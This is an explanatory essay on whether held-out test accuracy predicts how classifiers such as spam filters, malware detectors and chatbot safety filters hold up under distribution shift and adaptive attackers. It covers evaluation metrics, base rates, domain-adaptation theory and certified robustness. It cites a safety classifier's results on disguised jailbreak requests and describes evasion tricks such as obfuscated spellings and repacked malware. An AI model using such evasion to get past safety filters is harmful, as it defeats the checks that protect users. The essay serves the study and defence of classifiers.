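# Does held-out accuracy show that a classifier will survive changed inputs and adaptive attackers?

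## What a held-out test measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, a malware detector sorts programs into malicious and harmless ones, and a chatbot's safety filter sorts requests in a similar way. Engineers mostly build classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples, label each one correctly, set some aside, and run a training procedure that fits the program's internal parameters to the labels of the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the set-aside examples that the trained classifier labels correctly, and it is often the first number people quote about a classifier.

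*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks, public datasets with a fixed test portion, as the dominant method for evaluating machine learning models, and notes that researchers justify a new technique largely by beating the best earlier score. But a deployed classifier works on unlabelled inputs, sometimes for years. Those inputs change over time even without an attacker, and in a task such as spam filtering, spammers also change them deliberately. How well held-out accuracy predicts performance under either kind of change depends first on what it measures.

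### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a score, say between 0 and 1, that is higher for inputs that look more like the bad category. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also flags more harmless ones.

*CT0* (2026) describes a language model for computer security whose developers tested a fast classifier on WildJailbreak. This collection contains 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards and 210 harmless requests in a similar style. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 left the classifier and its scores unchanged but raised those rates to 95.5% and 16.2%.

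The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Fawcett (2003) points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that a missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a deleted legitimate message can be a disaster. For this reason, one early research group flagged mail only when its score was above 0.999.

### Random splits and cross-validation

The classifier's accuracy on its training examples doesn't show how well it will label new ones, because training chose its parameters to fit those examples. A program that memorised every training message would label all of them correctly but might mislabel a new one. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) explains that the standard theorems showing that a sample average is close to the true average do not apply to an average over the training data.

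Engineers split the labelled examples at random into a training set and a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The online textbook mlr3book gives the usual proportions as two thirds for training and one third for testing. This is a compromise, because too little training data makes the tested classifier worse than the one that will go into service, and too little test data makes the estimate unreliable.

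K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The analyst randomly divides the examples into k equal parts, or folds (commonly ten), trains the classifier on all but one, and records its errors on the one left out. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the errors over all the examples to get the estimate.

*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) distinguishes the error of a particular model from the average error of all the models that the same procedure would produce from other training sets of the same size. Anyone deploying a model wants to know the first. For ordinary linear regression, the paper proves that cross-validation estimates the second better, and that once the inputs are fixed, the estimate is statistically independent of the first. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because every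 example is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds correlated. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. These results all assume that every example comes from one unchanging distribution, so changed inputs cause none of these problems.

When a single frozen classifier is tested on a large, untouched test set, its held-out accuracy is an average over independent trials, so a textbook confidence bound applies to it.

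### The counts behind the percentages

The developers of CT0 also ran a slower classifier, built on the same model, over all 2,210 WildJailbreak requests:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,931 | 69 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 30 | 180 | 210 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items caught: 1,931 out of 2,000, or 96.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, 30 out of 210, or 14.3%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are bad, 1,931 out of 1,961, or 98.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate,

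$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true-positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true-positive rate}},$$

which comes to 97.5% here. Accuracy is 2,111 correct answers out of 2,210, or 95.5%. These are less impressive than they sound. A program that flagged every request without reading it would reach 90.5% accuracy on this test set and an F1 of 95%, because nine tenths of the requests are harmful.

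AUC is a common measure that requires the classifier's scores, not just counts of its correct and incorrect decisions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and CT0's fast classifier reached 0.966. Because AUC involves no threshold, it doesn't show how many errors of each kind the operator will see at the threshold in use.

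The true-positive and false-positive rates each come from one row of the table, so the proportion of harmful requests does not affect them. Precision, F1 and accuracy combine the rows and change with that proportion. Suppose a classifier with a 99% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate screens 100,000 requests. If half are harmful, it correctly flags 49,500 and wrongly flags 500, for a precision of 99%. If only one in a thousand is harmful, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so precision falls to 99 out of 1,098, or about 9%. Accuracy is 99% in both cases, but in the second a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

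If one request in a thousand were harmful and CT0's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would drop from 98.5% to about 0.7%. The actual precision would probably be higher, since the harmless requests in WildJailbreak resemble attacks and ordinary ones should set off fewer false alarms. Still, the 98.5% mostly reflects the mix of harmful and harmless requests in the test set.

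Psychologists and statisticians call the neglect of such proportions the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out its consequences for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. A small installation might log a million records a day, about twenty of them from two intrusions. Even if the detector caught all twenty, a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records would mean that only about two thirds of its alarms were real. With a false alarm on one in every 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still be paying attention to them.

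The proportion of each class in the test set can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose filter A catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail, while filter B catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%. On mail that is 80% spam, A is more accurate, by 97.2% to 95.8%. On mail that is 40% spam, B is more accurate, by 97.4% to 93.6%. This range is realistic, since Fawcett reports research datasets with anywhere from 16.6% to 88.2% spam. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) therefore insist in *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware detectors, that the share of malware in a test set match the share in use, which they put at roughly 10% of apps.

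### Where the i.i.d. assumption fails

Using held-out accuracy to estimate accuracy on future inputs requires the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that training, test and future examples are all drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the condition as $P_{tr}(X,Y) = P_{te}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the label, and $P_{tr}$ and $P_{te}$ are the distributions of the training data and of the data the classifier receives afterwards. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift.

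Randomly splitting a dataset makes its training and test parts similar, whatever the dataset contains. If the dataset is one office's mail from one month, both parts are samples of that mail. The test therefore measures in-distribution performance, which is performance on data from the same source as the training data. Adding more held-out messages from that month cannot show that next year's mail will be different. The test examples may also not be independent of the training examples. Malware comes in families of close variants, and Pendlebury and colleagues observe that one variant in the training set may be enough for a classifier to recognise many others in the test set. They split their own data by date.

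The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, classify shifts by which factor changes. Fawcett's description of spam in 2002 and 2003 has examples of all of them.

The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, can change while the relation between input and label stays the same, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call covariate shift. For example, the word "christmas" becomes much more common in spam late in the year. Even if a message with given wording is as likely to be spam in December as in July, accuracy can fall because a classifier is more accurate on some inputs than others. If a filter correctly classifies 99% of ordinary mail and 80% of Christmas offers, its overall accuracy drops from 98.6% to 95.2% when such offers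 grow from 2% to 20% of the mail.

In prior-probability shift, the proportion of bad items $P(y)$ changes, but spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. Over one month, the spam share of one user's daily mail ranged from 32% to 90%. This kind of shift is the easiest for a tester to handle because the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, so an operator who knows the new proportion can recompute accuracy and precision.

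No such repair works when the relation between input and label changes, which is called concept shift. The words "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam until a wave of messages asked for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank. In April 2003 spammers advertised "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards so heavily that terms specific to the campaign became strong evidence of spam, but soon afterwards most of those terms predicted very little. The old labels were correct when people made them, but a classifier that relies on them now applies an association that no longer exists.

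People also change their inputs in response to the classifier. When filters began to scan for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or broke up words with invisible formatting code. When filters began to use word statistics, spammers padded their messages with ordinary English. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that such an adversary can introduce any type of shift. They set aside shifts in which both factors change at once, because these are rare and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". Their claim that these shifts are rare is hard to reconcile with their own conclusion that adversaries tend to produce shifts of this general kind.

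The categories can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a single change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and prior-probability shift. An increase in spam, for instance, also makes the words that spammers use more common. Adversarial adaptation differs from the other categories more in its cause than in its mathematical form. Spammers would have written different spam if the operator had installed a different filter, so even a perfect sample of next year's mail would only show how they responded to one particular filter.

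### What "certifies" can mean

People sometimes say that a good test result certifies a classifier. The word covers claims of very different strength.

In the strict technical sense, a certificate is a proved bound. *Robust Privacy* (2026) gives the standard version for a single input $x$, which is a radius $R$ such that the prediction stays the same for every input $x'$ with $\|x' - x\|_p \leq R$, where $\|x' - x\|_p$ measures the distance between the two inputs. Some methods compute a cautious bound on everything the network could output within that radius. Others add random noise to the input many times, and their guarantee holds up to a small failure probability that the user chooses. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) adds that such a certificate is sound but not complete, meaning that an input without one may still be safe. A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction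 is correct, and it covers only changes inside the stated set. People can easily read "v.ia.g.ra" despite the dots, but whether a certificate covers them depends on how its designer measured distance. Held-out accuracy has no such guarantee, because its confidence bound, though also proved, applies only to further draws from the same distribution.

An operator who reads 99% in a test report and plans for about 99% in service is treating the figure as a forecast, which is a weaker claim than a guarantee. A forecast can be reliable without a theorem behind it, but it needs a track record from classifiers that people tested and then monitored under changed conditions.

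A still weaker claim is that the classifier with the higher held-out score will also be the better one elsewhere. This can be true even when held-out scores are poor forecasts of accuracy in service. If two classifiers score 95% and 90% and both lose fifteen points in service, the first is still better. Hardt thinks benchmarks are mainly good for ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that the ranking of models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carries over well to many other datasets, while the accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar ones. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet in little but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests,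 Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) draws the harsher conclusion that specific accuracy numbers are "essentially meaningless".

Hardt acknowledges that this stability has limits. On benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models, adding some weak models can change the order at the top. The ImageNet evidence also comes from a setting in which nobody was altering photographs to defeat the leading model. Spammers, by contrast, work against the filter they face. Once the top-ranked filter is deployed, it soon receives spam designed to beat it, while the runner-up does not. The two filters then face different inputs, so their order on a shared test set may not hold.

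## What theory guarantees after the inputs change

While the inputs stay the same, a held-out score carries a real guarantee. Write $e$ for the classifier's error rate over the whole distribution behind the test set, and $\hat e$ for the share of errors it makes on $n$ test examples. If the examples are i.i.d. and the engineers fixed the classifier before looking at their labels, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, gives

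$$\Pr\big(|\hat e - e| \geq t\big) \leq 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives the margin at 95% confidence, $t=\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$. For 10,000 examples the margin is 0.0136, so a classifier that scores 99% has a true accuracy within 1.4 points of that. This margin is conservative because the inequality holds for any classifier and any distribution. An exact binomial calculation for 100 errors in 10,000 gives a narrower range for the true error, between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

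Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee. Suppose a team scores 1,000 finished classifiers on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. For all 1,000 margins to hold at once with 95% confidence, each can have only a 0.005% chance of failing, which widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3. The guarantee weakens much more if the team uses earlier scores to build later classifiers. For example, if the test labels are coin flips, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. Suppose the team scores 1,000 sets of random guesses and reverses every set that falls below 50%. The sets then average only 50.4%, but their majority vote scores about 60% on the test set and is still only 50% accurate on new examples.

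*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold across domains. The error bounds that rest on it do not hold either, even with a fresh test set. Any guarantee about changed inputs therefore needs a further assumption about how they changed.

### When familiar inputs become more common

The simplest such assumption limits how much more common any input can become. Call the distribution behind the test set the source, $S$, and the distribution in use the target, $T$. Suppose that the labelling rule is the same in both, so that the classifier has the same probability $r(x)$ of being wrong on a given input $x$. Suppose also that no input is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test, or $P_T(x) \leq M\,P_S(x)$. Then

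$$e_T = \sum_x P_T(x)\,r(x) \;\leq\; M\sum_x P_S(x)\,r(x) = M\,e_S.$$

With a source error of 1% and $M=20$, the target error can be as high as 20%. It reaches that level only if all the classifier's mistakes fall on inputs that became twenty times as common. The actual rise is often much smaller. In the earlier example of Christmas offers, which grew from 2% to 20% of the mail, $M$ is 10 and the old error was 1.4%, so the bound allows 14%, but the error rose only to 4.8%. The bound also multiplies any uncertainty in the measured source error. If the true source error might be 1.2% rather than 1%, then $M=20$ allows 24%.

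If an input type was absent from the source, $M$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. A filter tested only on written messages could misclassify every message that consists of a picture, however many written messages it sorted correctly. An operator who knows that such messages make up at most 5% of the new mail can still apply the bound to the rest and add five percentage points to cover the picture messages, but the old test cannot supply that 5% limit.

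Finding $M$ is hard even without a new input type. Long messages rarely recur word for word, so almost none of next year's messages will be in the test set. The analyst has to group messages into types, compare how common each type is, and assume that the error rate within each type stays the same. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) rely on a similar ratio in their theorems about synthetic training data, and concede that one can hardly verify its existence in realistic settings.

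### The domain-adaptation bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a better-known bound that doesn't compare the frequency of individual inputs. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then applied to a new user's mail. The first version of the bound adds together the error on the training distribution, twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and a term for changes in the labelling rule. Nobody can estimate that largest difference accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Using it also makes the bound stricter than necessary, because old and new mail can differ in ways that don't affect any filter under consideration.

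They therefore restrict attention to a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, such as all linear filters that use a given list of words. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the class satisfies

$$e_T(h) \leq e_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(U_S,U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The source error $e_S(h)$ is what a held-out test estimates.

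The divergence $\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ compares two unlabelled samples, $U_S$ of old mail and $U_T$ of new mail. Two filters in the class may disagree on one share of the old mail and a different share of the new mail. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of filters. If some pair disagrees on 2% of the old mail and 30% of the new, this part of the bound is at least 28 points. Finding the exact maximum is usually computationally intractable, so analysts approximate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. The better it separates them, the further apart the two sets of mail are.

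The square-root term allows for sampling error in the divergence. Here $m'$ is the number of messages in each unlabelled sample, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, which measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. For linear filters with 99 word features, $d$ is 100. With 10,000 messages in each sample and $\delta=0.05$, the term is 1.78, which makes the guarantee useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 23 million messages from each source. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than these filters, so for them the formula mainly shows which quantities matter.

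The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on old and new mail that any single classifier in the class can reach:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\,[\,e_S(h)+e_T(h)\,].$$

It enters the bound because the proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that reaches this minimum. On new mail, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new mail exceeds their rate on old mail by at most half the divergence. On old mail they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$. Adding these gives the bound, apart from the allowance for sampling error.

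Without labels from the target, an analyst can estimate everything in the bound except $\lambda$. If users generally agree on what counts as spam, $\lambda$ may be small. But suppose a newsletter makes up 10% of both sets of mail, and the old users marked it as spam while the new user wants it. Any filter that treats all copies alike misclassifies them for either the old users or the new user, so $\lambda$ is at least 10%. The analyst cannot detect this disagreement from unlabelled messages, because the newsletter itself has not changed. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind inevitably contain both a divergence and a term that nobody can estimate in advance.

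Engineers can reduce the divergence by training a classifier on features that have similar distributions in both sets of mail, but this can raise $\lambda$. Suppose 10% of the old mail and 60% of the new mail is spam, and the features have the same distribution in both. Any filter based on these features flags the same share $q$ of each set. Its error is at least $|q-0.1|$ on the old mail and $|q-0.6|$ on the new mail, so its two errors add up to at least 0.5. No such filter can do well on both sets, even though the divergence is zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on $\lambda$ for methods of this kind.

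### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The earlier bound shows that learning succeeds if the divergence and $\lambda$ are both small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no training method can, in general, compensate for a large value of either term by studying the unlabelled target inputs. Many researchers had also relied on covariate shift, the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same. The theorems show that this assumption cannot replace the requirement that either term be small.

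The central example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The old inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. Each available classifier is a threshold rule, which gives label 1 to everything left of some cut and label 0 to everything else. The labelling rule has not changed, because no point has two labels. The divergence between old and new inputs is tiny, because every stretch of the line contains almost the same share of the old inputs as of the new ones. Yet a rule that gives every point label 0 has perfect held-out accuracy on the old inputs and is wrong on every new input.

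No training method can avoid this, because there is a second possible world in which the even-numbered points have label 0. The labelled old examples and the unlabelled new ones look the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to distinguish the two, and more data of the same kind would not help. Any classifier's error rates on new inputs in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or higher.

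The paper also examines reweighting, in which engineers give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 everywhere else. The best threshold rule predicts 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only between 0.99 and 1 and has an accuracy of 99%. Suppose all the new inputs then fall between 0.99 and 1. If they still have label 1, the classifier gets every one wrong, while reweighting would have produced a rule with no errors. If their label has changed to 0, the original classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The unlabelled inputs are the same in both cases, so engineers can't tell from them alone whether reweighting will help.

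Nobody expects labels in real mail to alternate from point to point. The theorems rule out a guarantee but don't establish how often training on old data works in practice. Ben-David and Urner also prove, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that unlabelled target data can in some settings reduce the number of labelled source examples a learner needs. Even in those settings, the total data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Yu and colleagues conclude that any method for handling changed inputs needs assumptions about the type and degree of change.

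Labelled examples from the new distribution make it possible to estimate the classifier's error there without assuming anything about how the mail changed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 500 random labelled messages is within 6.1 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. This estimate remains valid as long as the distribution does not change again.

### When the inputs depend on the classifier

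An adversary breaks that last condition. The bounds above assume that the target distribution does not depend on what the operator does, but spammers choose their messages in response to the filter. This can make $M$ very large. If the filter misses a kind of message that made up one in 10,000 of the spam messages in the test, spammers who discover this may send almost nothing else. $M$ for the spam would then be close to 10,000, and a filter that caught 99% of the spam in the test could catch almost none.

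Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a framework for predictions that change what they predict. Their opening example is a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it expects a default, and so makes the default more likely. They write $\theta$ for the parameters of the deployed model and $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces,

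$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $Z$ is an input with its outcome and $\ell$ is the loss. If $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, this is the error rate in service.

A held-out test of a replacement spam filter $\theta_1$ measures its accuracy on $\mathcal D(\theta_0)$, the mail that arrived under the old filter $\theta_0$. Once deployed, the new filter will face $\mathcal D(\theta_1)$ instead. For example, a new filter that recognises "v.ia.g.ra" may score 99% on the old mail, but spammers have no reason to keep using the dots after the switch.

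The usual response is to retrain on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that is already the best choice for the data it induces, if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution responds only mildly to changes in the model. The last condition, which they call $\varepsilon$-sensitivity, is

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\leq \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_2,$$

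where $W_1$ measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Spammers might switch from dotted spellings to pictures whenever the filter learns the dots, and back again once it has learned the pictures and forgotten the dots. Each new filter could score well on held-out mail and fail soon after deployment.

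*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that adversarial attacks can be viewed as a case of performative prediction. The definitions fit spam well, but the convergence theorem is harder to apply. It assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the inputs. That is doubtful for spam, because a small change in a threshold may let a whole campaign through, and the campaign may then grow a hundredfold. The framework also requires the same model to produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed, but spammers learn new tricks over the years. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) contrasts the assumption of a smooth response with models of what the people behind the inputs want.

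An operator who cannot predict the response can ask how bad the error could get. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, use the worst-case error over a set $\mathbb D$ of possible distributions,

$$\max_{D\in\mathbb D}\, e_D(h).$$

For an attacker who alters individual inputs, the corresponding quantity is the probability that a random input $x$ has at least one permitted alteration that makes the classifier wrong:

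$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\exists\, x'\in A(x):\ h(x')\neq y\,\big].$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of alterations that the attacker can make, including leaving $x$ unchanged. Whether we choose $A(x)$ or a set of distributions $\mathbb D$, the set has to be large enough to cover the changes attackers will find, but if it is too large, every classifier will have a high worst-case error. For example, if $\mathbb D$ contains two distributions with the same inputs and opposite labels, no classifier can have a worst-case error below 50%.

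An ordinary classifier can do badly in the worst case even when a good solution is easy to find. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and added a feature that imitated a background colour. The classifiers could have separated the training examples perfectly using the digits alone. But as the link between colour and class in training grew stronger, accuracy fell steadily on test data with the link reversed. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable connection with it elsewhere. A random held-out split keeps the link intact, so using the shortcut can improve a classifier's held-out accuracy.

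### A certificate for small changes

Attacking a classifier gives only a lower estimate of its worst-case error, because a better attack might find more mistakes. A certificate works from the other side, by proving that no change within a stated set alters the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show how to obtain one for almost any classifier $f$ that takes numerical inputs. They build a new classifier $g$ that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. If the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$, then the answer of $g$ stays the same for every change of length less than

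$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. The length of a change is its Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate.

If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, then $R$ is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The proof considers the least favourable classifier that could have produced those probabilities, which divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, a change of length 1 lowers the winning class's share of votes to $\Phi(2.33-1/0.5)$, or about 63%, so the class still wins. A change longer than $R$ could bring the share below half, and Cohen and colleagues prove that one cannot certify any larger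 set without knowing more about $f$.

In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates it from noisy copies. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, a cautious estimate of $p_A$ lowers the radius from 1.16 to about 1.15, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. In 2019 certifying one photograph from ImageNet in this way took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, were:

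| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without any change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are visually small. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, it would alter each by less than one step.

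By 2026 certificates took much less computation and covered larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and certifies images nearly ten times as fast. Other researchers avoid sampling by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. The gap between the two highest class scores, divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, is then a certified $\ell_2$ radius (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). With $L=1$ and a gap of 1, the radius is 0.71. Computing this radius takes one run of the network, and the guarantee is certain rather than highly probable. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies labels for individual pixels and reports a speed-up of more than 2,000 times over smoothing at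 equal robustness.

Lipschitz networks have been hard to make accurate. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier ones. They had to leave out attention, which most current language models use to relate words to one another, because it has no straightforward Lipschitz bound.

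Researchers have also started to apply certificates to security data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of network attacks and reports that its measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 points. The gap arises partly because the measured figure counts only inputs that the detector classified correctly before the attack. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so an attack designed against the detector itself might narrow the gap. The certified figure would hold against that attack too, if the changes stayed within the radius.

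Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly and with a large enough radius, so using it to predict accuracy under attack requires the i.i.d. assumption for the unaltered inputs. That assumption is reasonable if an attacker starts from an ordinary photograph and adds a little noise. But a spammer who writes a message from scratch isn't altering an ordinary one, and the new message may be far from everything in the test set.

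### Rewritten text and rebuilt malware

The numerical size of a change is a poor guide to whether it preserves a message's purpose. Suppose a filter represents each message by its word counts. Replacing one word with another lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, a change of length $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, which is already outside a radius of 1. Replacing all the words in a message of fifty different words with fifty others gives a length of 10, and padding a message with 400 different ordinary words gives 20. A spammer can do either and still sell the same product.

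A larger radius would bring a different problem, because no single radius separates harmless rewording from a change of meaning. "Please send us your password" and "Never send us your password" also differ by one word. If the filter had a certificate of radius 1.5 at either message, it would have to give the phishing attempt and the warning the same label.

Brau and colleagues define robustness for any measure of distance, so a certificate could in principle cover, for example, every message within three inserted, deleted or replaced characters of the original. That would include "v.ia.g.ra", which adds three dots, but not a complete paraphrase, which attackers can now get from a language model in seconds.

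Malware authors have even more freedom, because very different files can behave the same way. An author can compile the same source code with different settings, or compress the program and attach a small routine that unpacks it at startup. Either step can change most of the file without changing the damage the program does. Arbitrary small changes to the bytes, however, will often stop a program from running. A certificate for small numerical changes to the file would therefore cover many broken programs but not the recompiled or compressed malware.

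## Fresh test sets and the link between old and new accuracy

Theory cannot rule out a collapse in accuracy on changed inputs or show how often one happens. To find out, researchers have collected new test data and run existing classifiers on it. With photographs, models that score higher on the old test set usually score higher on the new one too, and the relation is sometimes surprisingly regular. These studies are the best evidence in favour of held-out accuracy. But in the same studies, most models score lower on the new data, and on some datasets the relation weakens or reverses.

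### Two rebuilt test sets

The mildest change to study is a new test set collected in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had competed on the same test images from both datasets for almost ten years, so their models might have become tuned to those images. The same group had already found that accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 percentage points on a new CIFAR-10 test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018).

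For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the old ones and matched the original mix of search keywords. Two of them labelled the images, a job students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in roughly the original period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then picked out the images that showed a given category from grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also included images from the old test set, so that the researchers could measure how often workers selected those. They then chose 10,000 new images with similar selection rates.

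Every model they tested lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Test set and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank | Errors grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 | 2.0 |
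| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 | 1.3 |

The models ranked in almost the same order on the new test sets as on the old ones. Recht and colleagues also point out that the better models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, and conclude that robustness improves with accuracy. But the number of errors grew by a larger factor for the better models. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 1.6 errors per hundred images to 4.5, so someone who had planned for a certain number of mistakes a day would see nearly three times as many.

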